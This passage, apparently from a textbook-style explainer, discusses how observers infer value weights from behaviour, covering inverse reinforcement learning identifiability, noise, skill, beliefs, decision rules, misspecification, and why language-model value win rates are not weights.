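Rolland and colleagues give a version of the rank condition for weights on known features. With d features and two environments, the unknowns are V₁, V₂ and the d weights, and each state-action pair gives one equation linking the weights to V₁ and another linking V₁ to V₂. If some combination of the features gives the same score to every action, the rank must be 2|S| + d − 1, because the equations can't rule out a constant added to the reward through that combination. Otherwise, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the weights exactly. The condition is easier to meet with fewer features.

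Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the squared error of the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the typical error. The guarantee doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state. It also holds if no weights fit perfectly, in which case the estimate approaches the best-fitting ones. They also extend earlier identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones such as a car's position and speed.

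Their measure of error puts the most emphasis on the combinations of weights that affect behaviour most. Combinations that have no effect don't count at all, so the measured error can be tiny even when some weights are badly wrong.

### When known values are still not enough

One such case is a value that amounts to potential shaping. Suppose the doctor gets a housing loan when she moves to the village. She receives 0.9 in the year of the move, pays 0.1 for each year she practises there and repays 1 when she leaves. At her discount factor, these payments have a total discounted value of zero whether she stays forever or leaves after a year. If the cash from the loan is listed as a third value, the observer cannot infer its weight from any choice she makes between city and village.

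Values that always rise and fall together cause a similar problem, as they would have for PROGRESA. If every patient the doctor treats also thanks her, the observer can find only the combined weight on service and gratitude. An observer who leaves gratitude off the list will attribute all of its weight to service. If sunshine is one of the values, the observer can't identify its weight, just as they couldn't with a free reward function.

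An observer who only wants to match the agent's performance does not need to know the agent's weights. If a program achieves the same total as the doctor on every value, its weighted sum equals hers for any weights. Methods built on known features can therefore imitate an expert well without recovering the expert's weights.

### How accurately programs infer weights

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* trains programs to handle several values at once. Some recent methods use a teacher's comparisons of behaviours to learn both the values and how to pursue them. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such a method performed about as well as one given the true rewards, on tasks including energy management and motorway driving. *LEMUR* (2026) learns from several teachers whose preferences conflict. It outperformed other recent methods on simulated control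 and robotics tasks, mostly with computer programs as teachers. These tests measure performance, which can be good even when the learned rewards differ from the teachers'.

Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, test the weights themselves. They first train a program to behave well under any weights, then run it with many sets of weights and record the total it achieves on each value. Next, they train a neural network to estimate the weights from these totals. They make three quarters of the training examples slightly inefficient by adding wasted steps, so that the network also learns to handle imperfect demonstrations.

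In one test, the program steers through a grid to one of ten treasures, and each step costs it time. The researchers knew exactly which weights lead to each treasure. These are some of their results:

| Treasure | Weights on treasure that lead there | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.21 to 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.75 |

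The method's estimates fell within the correct range for all ten treasures. Estimates from two older methods did so for eight or nine of the ten each time.

Under this accuracy measure, an estimate is correct if it falls in the right range, even if it is far from the true weight. For example, an agent with a weight of 0.98 on treasure would go to treasure 10, and the network's estimate of 0.75 would count as correct. The estimates are close to the middle of each range, as expected from a network that minimises squared error on evenly spread weights. They depend on the weights used in training as well as the behaviour.

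The researchers used two harder tasks with more values. In one, a program collects items near a road while balancing speed, traffic rules and the risk of being hit by a car. For a very cautious agent with a weight of 0.44 on avoiding collisions, the new method inferred 0.44. It was less accurate about obeying traffic rules, inferring 0.04 when the true weight was 0.09. One of the older methods put no weight on avoiding collisions. The other put at least 99 percent of the weight on saving time for all four kinds of agent, though the true weight was never above 12 percent.

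In the remaining task, a program collects red, green and yellow items alongside another agent that wants only the red ones. The "cooperative" version had weights of 0.30 on collecting red items, 0.15 on collecting each of the other colours, and 0.30 on the other agent getting red items. From efficient demonstrations, the new method inferred weights of 0.07 for collecting red items and 0.28 for each of the other colours, wrongly ranking red below them.

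The likely reason is that this program gains just as much when the other agent picks up a red item as when it picks one up itself. It can therefore leave the red items to the other agent and spend its time on green and yellow ones. An agent that doesn't care much about collecting red items would do the same.

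## Separating weights from mistakes, beliefs and other decision rules

The program that left the red items to its partner looked as if it didn't want them, even though it had made no mistakes and the researchers knew all its values. Observers rarely know all of a person's values, and people make slips, fail at what they attempt and misjudge what their actions will do. Some people don't weigh their values against each other at all.

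Suppose a hotel manager cares about guests' comfort and about saving energy. Each is scored from 0 to 100, and her hotel scores badly on energy. A low weight on energy would explain this, but so would several other things, and each has to be checked in a different way.

### Random error

Say her weights are 0.6 for comfort and 0.4 for energy. She compares two heating plans, and the first scores 10 points more on comfort and 10 fewer on energy. Its total is therefore higher by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. In the softmax model, which economists call the logit model, she picks it with probability

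1 / (1 + exp(−2/σ))

where σ measures how noisy her choices are. The table also includes a second pair of plans, in which 10 more points of comfort mean 20 fewer of energy.

| Weights on comfort and energy | Noise (σ) | Picks comfort in first pair | Picks comfort in second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling both weights. The observer can recover only each weight divided by σ, which is 0.3 for comfort and 0.2 for energy in the first row, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other two. The observer can still recover the ratio of the comfort weight to the energy weight, which is 1.5 in every row.

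*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) removes the ambiguity by fixing the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1. The remaining scale then measures how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. This is a convention, and it makes agents comparable only if they face the same range of consequences.

A single bad choice is weak evidence of a low weight. In the first row, the manager picks the plan she likes less 27 percent of the time. If she faces the same pair five times and the observer goes by the majority, the observer's chance of misjudging her preference falls to about 12 percent. Repeated choices average out random slips but not the effect of a low weight, which consistently shifts her choices in the same direction.

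Even the ratio can be wrong if the noise differs between values. Suppose she judges comfort by walking round the rooms but works out energy savings from confusing bills, so that σ is 1 when she trades comfort against cost and 2 when she trades energy against cost. An observer who estimates each weight from a separate set of choices gets 0.6 for comfort and 0.2 for energy, and concludes that comfort matters three times as much as energy savings.

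The observer can correct this because cost appears in both sets of choices. If cost's true weight is 0.5, its estimated weight will be 0.5 in the first set and 0.25 in the second. Relative to cost, comfort then has a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and energy has a weight of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, which restores the ratio of 1.5.

### Lack of skill

Errors caused by incompetence don't average out. Suppose the manager spends $10,000 on insulation. A good installer would have delivered 20 extra points of energy saving, but she hires a bad one and gets 5. An observer who looks only at the result will think she passed up 15 free points, which no positive weight on energy can explain. The $10,000 she gave up is better evidence of her weights here than the 5 points she got, because she expected it to buy 20.

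But her spending can mislead too, because she may not attempt such projects if she knows she is bad at them. Her decision then depends on her weight multiplied by her skill. A manager with a weight of 0.4 who expects 5 points for her money and one with a weight of 0.1 who expects 20 both expect a weighted gain of 2. If the $10,000 is worth 5 to each of them, neither spends it.

To tell the two managers apart, an observer can offer them the result instead of the task. If a contractor guarantees 20 points for the same money, the first manager sees a gain of 8 and accepts, while the second still sees a gain of 2 and refuses. The observer can also check how well a manager does on a value she clearly prizes. If her attempts to improve comfort also achieve a quarter of what they should, poor skill is the more likely explanation for the energy score.

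### False beliefs

A heat pump would cost the manager 10 points of comfort and save 30 points of energy if it worked in her building. She thinks it will work with probability p, so she installs it if

w_energy × p × 30 > w_comfort × 10

Her belief and her weight on energy appear only as a product. In the table, the weight on comfort is 1.

| Weight on energy | Believed chance that the pump works | Expected gain | Installs the pump? | Installs it with a guaranteed 30 points? |
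|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 9 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 9 | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 9 | No | No |

Changing the size of the pump wouldn't help. The product is 0.3 in every row, so all three managers would switch at the same point. The guarantee works because the managers' beliefs no longer affect the decision. A guaranteed 15 points would distinguish the first two managers, since it is worth 15 to one and 7.5 to the other.

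*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) uses the same order in a general proof that builds on work by Lu. The agent's choices between options with certain results identify its utility. Once the observer knows the utility, the agent's choices between uncertain options identify its beliefs.

This is harder with realistic amounts of data. Helzner simulated agents choosing among uncertain options and found that the choices barely separated beliefs from utilities, because a change in one could almost cancel a change in the other. With the total number of choices held fixed, replacing some of them with gambles whose probabilities everyone knew narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1 percent, even though such gambles should help. Helzner did not design the gambles to be as informative as possible, so an observer may do better by picking choices on which rival explanations disagree, as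 with the heat pump.

The problem is worse when choices affect later options. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that behaviour alone can't identify preferences, beliefs and the discount factor together. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are about 300 unknowns and only 20 independent choice probabilities. Economists often avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match what actually happens. An observer who assumes this will mistake a manager's false belief about heat pumps for a low weight on energy.

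If the observer already knows what the agent wants, they can instead infer what the agent believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). The researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, so they could infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances.

Some random error in people's choices can help identify their beliefs. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), people chose between two cages after seeing evidence. If they never erred, their choices would show only the point at which they switch cages, and a continuum of beliefs would fit the same choices. With some random error, the frequency of each choice also carries information, and the model identifies their beliefs, though large errors can make this hard in practice. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random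 Utility Models* (2026) likewise proves that choices can reveal mistaken beliefs in principle, given enough assumptions about how people gather information.

Outside the laboratory, an observer can ask the manager what she expects the pump to do, or see whether her choice changes when she learns more. If she installs the pump after an identical one works well next door, her earlier belief about it had probably stopped her.

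### Missing values and hidden constraints

Suppose the manager's weights are 0.4 on energy and 0.3 on quiet, but the observer has left quiet off the list. If each point of energy that a pump saves also costs a point of quiet, she responds to energy savings as if her weight were

0.4 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.1

If each point gained on energy meant losing 1.5 points of quiet, the apparent weight on energy would be −0.05, and she would seem to dislike saving energy. The observer can correct for this by looking at savings that make no noise, such as insulation. If she is much keener on those, the observer has missed something about pumps.

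A hidden constraint can produce similar behaviour. Say she refuses to replace the hotel's old windows, although new ones would improve both comfort and energy. She may love the old windows, or the law may protect them. An observer can test this by offering windows that save more and more energy. If she would accept them once they saved 40 points of energy, her attachment is a value, and the saving at which she switches shows its weight. If no saving is enough, a constraint is more likely, though a very large weight would produce the same refusals.

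Checking the law would be quicker. If it forbids new windows, she never had that option, and including it in the list of her options risks the kind of error that Freedman and colleagues found when a robot's list of a person's options included a better route that the person didn't have.

### Rules that are not weighted sums

The manager may be using a rule that doesn't add up scores. She might insist on a minimum level of comfort and then save as much energy as she can. She might put comfort strictly first and use energy only to break ties, or she might choose the plan whose lower score is highest.

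We could offer her three plans, each with a comfort score followed by an energy score: (80, 50), (40, 70) and (20, 90). We could then offer her four others: (86, 10), (85, 52), (63, 63) and (60, 66).

| Rule | Choice from first menu | Choice from second menu |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 on comfort and 0.4 on energy | (80, 50) | (85, 52) |
| Comfort of at least 60, then most energy saved | (80, 50) | (60, 66) |
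| Comfort first, energy only to break ties | (80, 50) | (86, 10) |
| Highest worse score | (80, 50) | (63, 63) |

On the first menu, every rule picks the plan that saves the least energy. An observer who assumes a weighted sum learns only that the agent's weight on comfort is at least 0.40. The second menu separates the four rules, but other weights might still explain some of the choices.

Choosing (60, 66) over (85, 52) would require a weight on comfort of at most 0.36, which contradicts the first choice. No weights select (63, 63), since it is an unsupported option. Choosing (86, 10) gives up 42 points of energy for one point of comfort, which a weighted sum can explain if the weight on comfort is at least 0.98. A choice offering an even smaller gain in comfort could rule out 0.98, but some higher weight would still fit. So an observer can't tell a strict priority from a sufficiently large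 weight using any finite set of choices.

Fast-diminishing returns could also explain the choice of (63, 63), as with the farmer's fifth plan. An agent who values each score x at −1/x³ and weights the two values equally picks (80, 50) and then (63, 63).

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a method for inferring priority orderings from how often an agent prefers one option to another. It allows for people who ignore small differences. Each value i has a tolerance ε_i and a number α_i for how consistently the agent applies it. The probability that the agent considers x significantly better than y on that value is

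1 / (1 + exp(−α_i·(r_i(x) − r_i(y) − ε_i)))

where r_i is the score on that value. The agent prefers x if it is significantly better on the first value. If neither option is significantly better, the second value decides, and so on down the list. A computer searches for the scores, order, tolerances and consistency that make the observed preferences most likely. The observer doesn't have to name the values in advance, and a short list usually suffices because low priorities matter only when everything above them is close to a tie.

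A tolerance can also produce a cycle of preferences, which no weighted sum allows. Suppose the manager puts comfort first but ignores differences of 5 points or less. She prefers (50, 70) to (54, 60) and (54, 60) to (58, 50), because comfort differs by only 4 points in each pair and the first plan saves more energy. But she prefers (58, 50) to (50, 70), because the 8-point difference in comfort exceeds her tolerance. Tests of revealed preference would classify this cycle as irrational, although she followed her rule exactly.

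Hüyük and colleagues treat a constraint as a special case of ranked goals, in which meeting the constraint comes first. Their examples come from medicine, including cancer treatment, where doctors want to shrink a tumour without destroying too many white blood cells.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, an observer can't infer an agent's values by finding the combination of values and mistakes that best fits everything the agent does.

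They use the word *planner* for whatever turns an agent's values into behaviour, including its skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour π and wants to split it into a planner p and a reward function R, so that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π, which proves the theorem.

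If the manager picks (80, 50) from the first menu, for example, all of these explanations fit:

- She values comfort and saving energy, and she chooses well.
- She wants guests to suffer and energy to go to waste, and she always picks the plan that is worst by her own standards.
- She values nothing and picks that plan out of habit.
- All she wants is to pick the plans she does pick, and she succeeds every time.

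Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does in them. In this respect, the problem is worse than potential shaping, which observers can sometimes resolve by changing the environment.

Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and their argument has three steps:

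1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few lines of code can turn the behaviour into the "habit" explanation or the "wants whatever she does" explanation. These are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

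This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which such basic operations are short. The third step alone shows that the appeal to simplicity fails, because an explanation with every weight reversed is useless.

They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify every bias precisely, including how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate and why it sways them less for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as mistakes. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, and it would be hard to prove because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

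### What an observer can add

To make the inference possible, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these, but people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must already share some.

Weak assumptions rule out the strangest explanations. If the manager does better than chance at getting what she wants, she doesn't have the reversed values. If comfort and energy are the only things she values, her goal isn't simply to make whatever choices she makes. But these assumptions don't determine the size of her weights. A manager who gives energy a weight of 0.4 but overlooks half of every saving makes the same choices as one who gives it a weight of 0.2 and overlooks nothing.

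The observer could ask her what trade-offs she would accept. If she says she would give up one point of comfort for two of energy, but her choices suggest she would want four, she may be overlooking savings. Her answer is extra evidence but doesn't settle the question, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

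A model of how she plans would also help, and the observer can try to learn one from a task where her goal is known. Suppose she plays a training game in which her pay depends only on energy saved, and she overlooks half of the savings. The observer can then correct for such oversights when inferring her weights at the hotel, provided she makes the same mistakes there.

We could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has four tens. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell which explanation was right from her code, as long as the variables meant what their names suggested. For a human Alice, we could watch what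 she did when she knew Bob's cards, which would remove the belief from the decision, as the guarantee did for the heat pump.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Every model of how people plan will be somewhat inaccurate. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which inaccuracies make the inferred reward function wrong even with unlimited data.

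| What the observer assumes | What the agent really does | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best actions | Anything else | Nothing guaranteed |
| Softmax | Softmax with a different amount of noise | The order of all policies, from best to worst |
| Softmax | Takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Which policies are best |
| Either of these | The same, but with a different discount factor or different effects of its actions | Nothing guaranteed |

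The third row is reassuring for someone who wants to help the agent choose, but not for someone who wants to infer its weights. Suppose the manager picks the better of any two plans 80 percent of the time, however much better it is. In one pair, the first plan offers 10 more points of comfort and 10 fewer of energy than the second. In another, it offers 20 more of comfort and 10 fewer of energy. If she weights comfort at 0.6 and energy at 0.4, she prefers the first plan in both pairs.

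An observer who assumes softmax infers from the equal percentages that the difference in total is the same for both pairs. But the pairs differ only by 10 extra points of comfort, so comfort seems to have a weight of zero. The observer then has to explain her choices with a negative weight on energy. The inferred weights match her preference in each pair, but both are badly wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the method can't guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one, a distance they describe as very large. The same is true of errors about what the agent's actions lead to. In 2022, they had expected a nearly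 correct discount factor to lead to a nearly correct reward.

Tiny errors in the observed behaviour are even worse, because they can make it impossible to guarantee that the inferred preferences are any closer to the true ones than the maximum distance. For example, someone who picks a plan 50.1 percent of the time and someone who picks it 49.9 percent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences.

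These are worst-case results, and most of them allow the reward to be almost anything. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, provided that the true reward is still among them. In the example of the doctor who chose the free clinic, a small error in the discount factor had a small effect because the observer knew that she valued only pay and service. If her true discount factor is 0.91 instead of 0.9, the lower limit on her weight on pay relative to service rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, and the upper limit doesn't change.

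### Assuming only a limit on the mistakes

An observer can also assume only that the agent's mistakes don't lose it too much reward, without modelling the mistakes themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function under which the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated limit, ε. When several agents share a goal, each can have a different limit, and the observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every agent's limit.

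The same calculation works for several choices by one agent. Suppose the manager picks (80, 50) from the first menu and (63, 63) from the second. No weights make both choices optimal. But if each choice can fall up to 5 points short of the best total, her weight on comfort is between 0.35 and 0.48. With a limit of 2 points, it is between 0.38 and 0.39, and with a limit of 1 point, no weight fits both choices. The narrow range is reliable only if the limit is right. If she was really choosing the plan whose lower score was highest, none of these ranges describes her.

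Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one shortcut, so none of them was close to optimal. The researchers scored the truly best behaviour using the inferred reward and measured how far it fell below the highest possible score, so zero is ideal. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method based on softmax-like behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

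They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required up to five tools, with demonstrations from people or systems that could each use only one tool correctly. The learned model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for the standard method.

Someone still has to supply the limits. When nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking performance. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

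## Reading value rankings of language models

People increasingly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for advice on choices in which two things they care about conflict. The models' answers favour some values over others, and researchers have begun to rank those values by counting which ones win. Most of them proceed like this:

1. Give the model many dilemmas, each with two options.
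2. Label each option with the value it serves.
3. Count how often the model picks each value's option.

The result is a *win rate*. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, define it for two values i and j as

R_ij = (dilemmas in which the model picked i over j) / (dilemmas between i and j)

A value's overall win rate is the average of its rates against each of the other values.

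A value's win rate measures how often the model's choices favoured that value. It is therefore a satisfaction level, and depends on the dilemmas as well as on the model's value weights. The value ranked first may not be the one the model cares about most.

### How the stakes change a win rate

Suppose a model's choices follow the logit model, and it weighs personal growth against closeness to family. In each dilemma, one option offers x_g units of growth and the other offers x_f units of closeness. With the noise scale fixed at 1, the model picks growth with probability

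1 / (1 + exp(−(w_g·x_g − w_f·x_f)))

| Weight on growth | Weight on family | Growth at stake | Family at stake | Growth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% |

If a model gives growth and family equal weight, it chooses growth half the time when the stakes are equal and 88 percent of the time when the stakes are 3 for growth and 1 for family. At those stakes, it still chooses growth 73 percent of the time if it gives family twice as much weight. An observer who sees only the 88 percent can't tell whether the model gives growth more weight or the dilemmas had more growth at stake.

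The dilemmas in a collection have different stakes. Suppose growth has 3 units at stake and family has 1 in four out of five dilemmas, and the amounts are swapped in the rest. A model that weights the two values equally then picks growth 73 percent of the time. With the opposite mix, it picks growth 27 percent of the time. More dilemmas from the same source would make either figure more precise, but not closer to 50 percent.

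Some researchers rank values using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, instead of simple win rates. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rated 16 values this way from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the competing values, but they treat every dilemma between the same two values alike, regardless of how much of each was at stake.

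### Real dilemmas with unmeasured stakes

Chen and colleagues wanted real dilemmas, so they took 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums. One forum covers careers, another covers friendship, and in the other two people ask men or women for advice. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and two of the researchers accepted 92 percent of the 800 labels they checked. The researchers then grouped the 2,288 different values into four broad ones.

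GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each chose an option in every dilemma. About 92.5 percent of their choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. In all three models, "Benevolence & Connection" had the lowest win rate, significantly below "Exploration & Growth".

The researchers neither varied nor measured how much of each value was at stake, so their result is evidence about outcomes but not about weights. In one post, for example, someone must choose between moving to a city for fulfilment and staying in a small town for stability. The labels would be the same whether that person was slightly bored in the town or miserable there.

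This matters most when Chen and colleagues compare forums. They describe the models as placing more weight on security in the women's advice forum, where it won more often than in the careers forum. But a model with constant weights would behave the same way if more security was at stake in the women's forum posts, for example physical safety rather than a steady salary.

Labelling each option with a single value adds another difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge. If staying in the town would also keep someone close to friends, the count attributes the choice to stability alone, even though connection contributed to it. But the dataset lists the costs and benefits of each option, so researchers could try to score the stakes and estimate weights from the same posts.

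### Questionnaires against forced conflicts

Another approach is to ask a model about its values and compare its answers with its choices. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) first gave ten models a standard 40-item psychological questionnaire covering ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Then they gave the models scenarios in which two values conflicted, using 12 pairs of values and 36 templates from public, professional and personal life. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a value, from 1 to 6. Because some models score higher on everything, the researchers compared each value with the same model's other values.

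| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflict | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

These changes show that a questionnaire is a poor guide to what models do in a conflict, but not that the weights changed. On the questionnaire, a model answers questions about each value without having to give up another, much like the students who gave Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt direct importance ratings. In the conflicts, the model does have to give something up, but the researchers controlled only which values clashed, not how much of each was at stake.

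The choice of pairs limits the comparison further. Benevolence is paired only with power and achievement, while tradition is paired only with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. No chain of conflicts links the two groups, so even if we knew the stakes perfectly, we couldn't infer how a model weighs benevolence against tradition.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models under pressure, telling them that delay would cause systemic failure and that they had to choose at once. Security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. These shifts may reflect a change in priorities, but a model with fixed weights could respond in the same way, because a threat of systemic failure also puts more security at stake.

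Making dilemmas more serious isn't enough to solve the problem. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps. It scored each value by how often the models chose it, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Gemini's score for fairness rose from 0.026 at the first step to 0.182 at the last. But later steps also introduced new conflicts, and the models had their earlier choices in context. The rise could come from the higher stakes, the new conflicts or a tendency to stay consistent.

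### Controlled options without measured amounts

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) controls its options much more tightly. The model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, who might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swap the styles and ask the model whether the user would choose the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

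Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the value 30 percent of the time on average, and each did so less than half the time. Showing them more examples made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33 percent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent.

Swapping the styles is a good way to separate two things that had always occurred together, and a study of weights needs the same kind of separation. But this benchmark tests which cue a model uses to predict someone else's choice. It doesn't measure the model's own weights, or even how well its choices satisfy its own values. It also doesn't vary how much harm or justice is at stake.

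The value-based prediction isn't clearly right either, because a user who cared only about formal writing would have made the same earlier choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rate.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, come closer to estimating weights. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas and recorded whether each option promotes, violates or doesn't affect four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. These score +1, −1 and 0. If Δ_v is the difference between the two options' scores on value v, the model is

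log-odds of choosing the first option = sum of w_v·Δ_v over the four values

Unlike a simple count of wins, this allows one option to serve several values. The researchers fitted it to 12 language models and 25 physicians, and rejected the hypothesis of equal weights for 10 of the models and 11 of the physicians.

The scores record only the direction of each effect. An option that slightly reduces a patient's say in treatment gets the same −1 for autonomy as one that confines the patient against their will. The fitted weight on autonomy therefore combines how much the decision-maker cares about it with how much of it was typically at stake in these 50 cases. The scores are also uncertain. Other physicians who rescored the cases agreed with the original scores 70 percent of the time, though most disagreements were over whether an option affected a value at all.

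### What win rates are good for

Win rates may be more useful than weights for predicting how a model will behave. When a person asks whether to leave a job, the model's recommendation affects their life whatever combination of weights and stakes produced it. Chen and colleagues used problems that people had actually posted. If models usually recommend growth over connection in such cases, many users will hear that advice, which is a reasonable concern.

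Win rates can also predict behaviour that questionnaires miss. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of the 16 values when asked, but first in their choices. The ratings from choices helped to predict risky behaviour, both in the same dilemmas and in HarmBench, a separate test of harmful behaviour. Choices may also depend less than questionnaire answers on how the prompt is worded. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording the prompts made questionnaire results vary by 9.3 percent, on a standard measure of variation, and decisions in scenarios by 2.5 percent.

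Comparisons between models are safer than rankings within one model. In Chiu and colleagues' ranking, care was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four faced the same dilemmas, so the difference must come from the models. It could reflect different weights, different beliefs about what the actions would lead to, or different amounts of noise.

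The case against reading win rates as weights is strongest when someone wants to predict a model's behaviour in new situations or change it. Suppose a developer sees that connection rarely wins and trains the model to give it more weight. If connection lost only because little of it was at stake in those dilemmas, the retrained model may weight it too heavily and start telling people to turn down good jobs to avoid missing an occasional family dinner.

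### Varying the stakes

To support a claim about weights, researchers have to vary the amount of each value at stake separately. The amounts must cover a wide enough range for the model to switch from one option to the other. Repeating questions helps measure noise, and testing the fitted weights on new menus shows whether they hold beyond the original ones.

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, varied both sides of a trade-off. They asked six models, acting as a user's assistant, whether to accept between €0.10 and €1,000 in return for waiting, walking, going hungry or enduring pain. The researchers looked for the payment each model would accept half the time. At that payment the two options have equal totals, so it gives the trade-off rate whatever the noise scale.

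The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are evidence about the models' value weights, but only for particular wordings of the request. Writing the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49. Llama 3.3's price was €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese.

Some models even rejected money when no wait was required, which no positive weight on money can explain. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious, which suggests that they rejected it because of a belief about the offer, not a dislike of money. The models were also deciding for someone else, so their prices may partly reflect guesses about what a typical user would want.

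*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies a similar idea to choices between different quantities of goods, including human lives in different countries. It fits a logarithmic utility curve to each good and calculates how much of one is worth a given amount of another. These exchange rates may not hold across deployment contexts, though, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences between countries change with the context.

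The most thorough attempt to estimate weights is by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Three models played three games with a scripted partner:

- In the public goods game, players can give up tokens to benefit both of them.
- In the collective-risk game, they must contribute enough between them to avoid the risk of a loss.
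- In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can run out.

The researchers used 500 scenarios per game, varying the payoffs, the starting inequality and the environmental stakes. They played 100 of them ten times each to measure noise. They also told each model the rule its partner would follow, which reduces the chance of mistaking a model's false belief about its partner for a preference.

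Apart from a constant, they assume that a model values an outcome at

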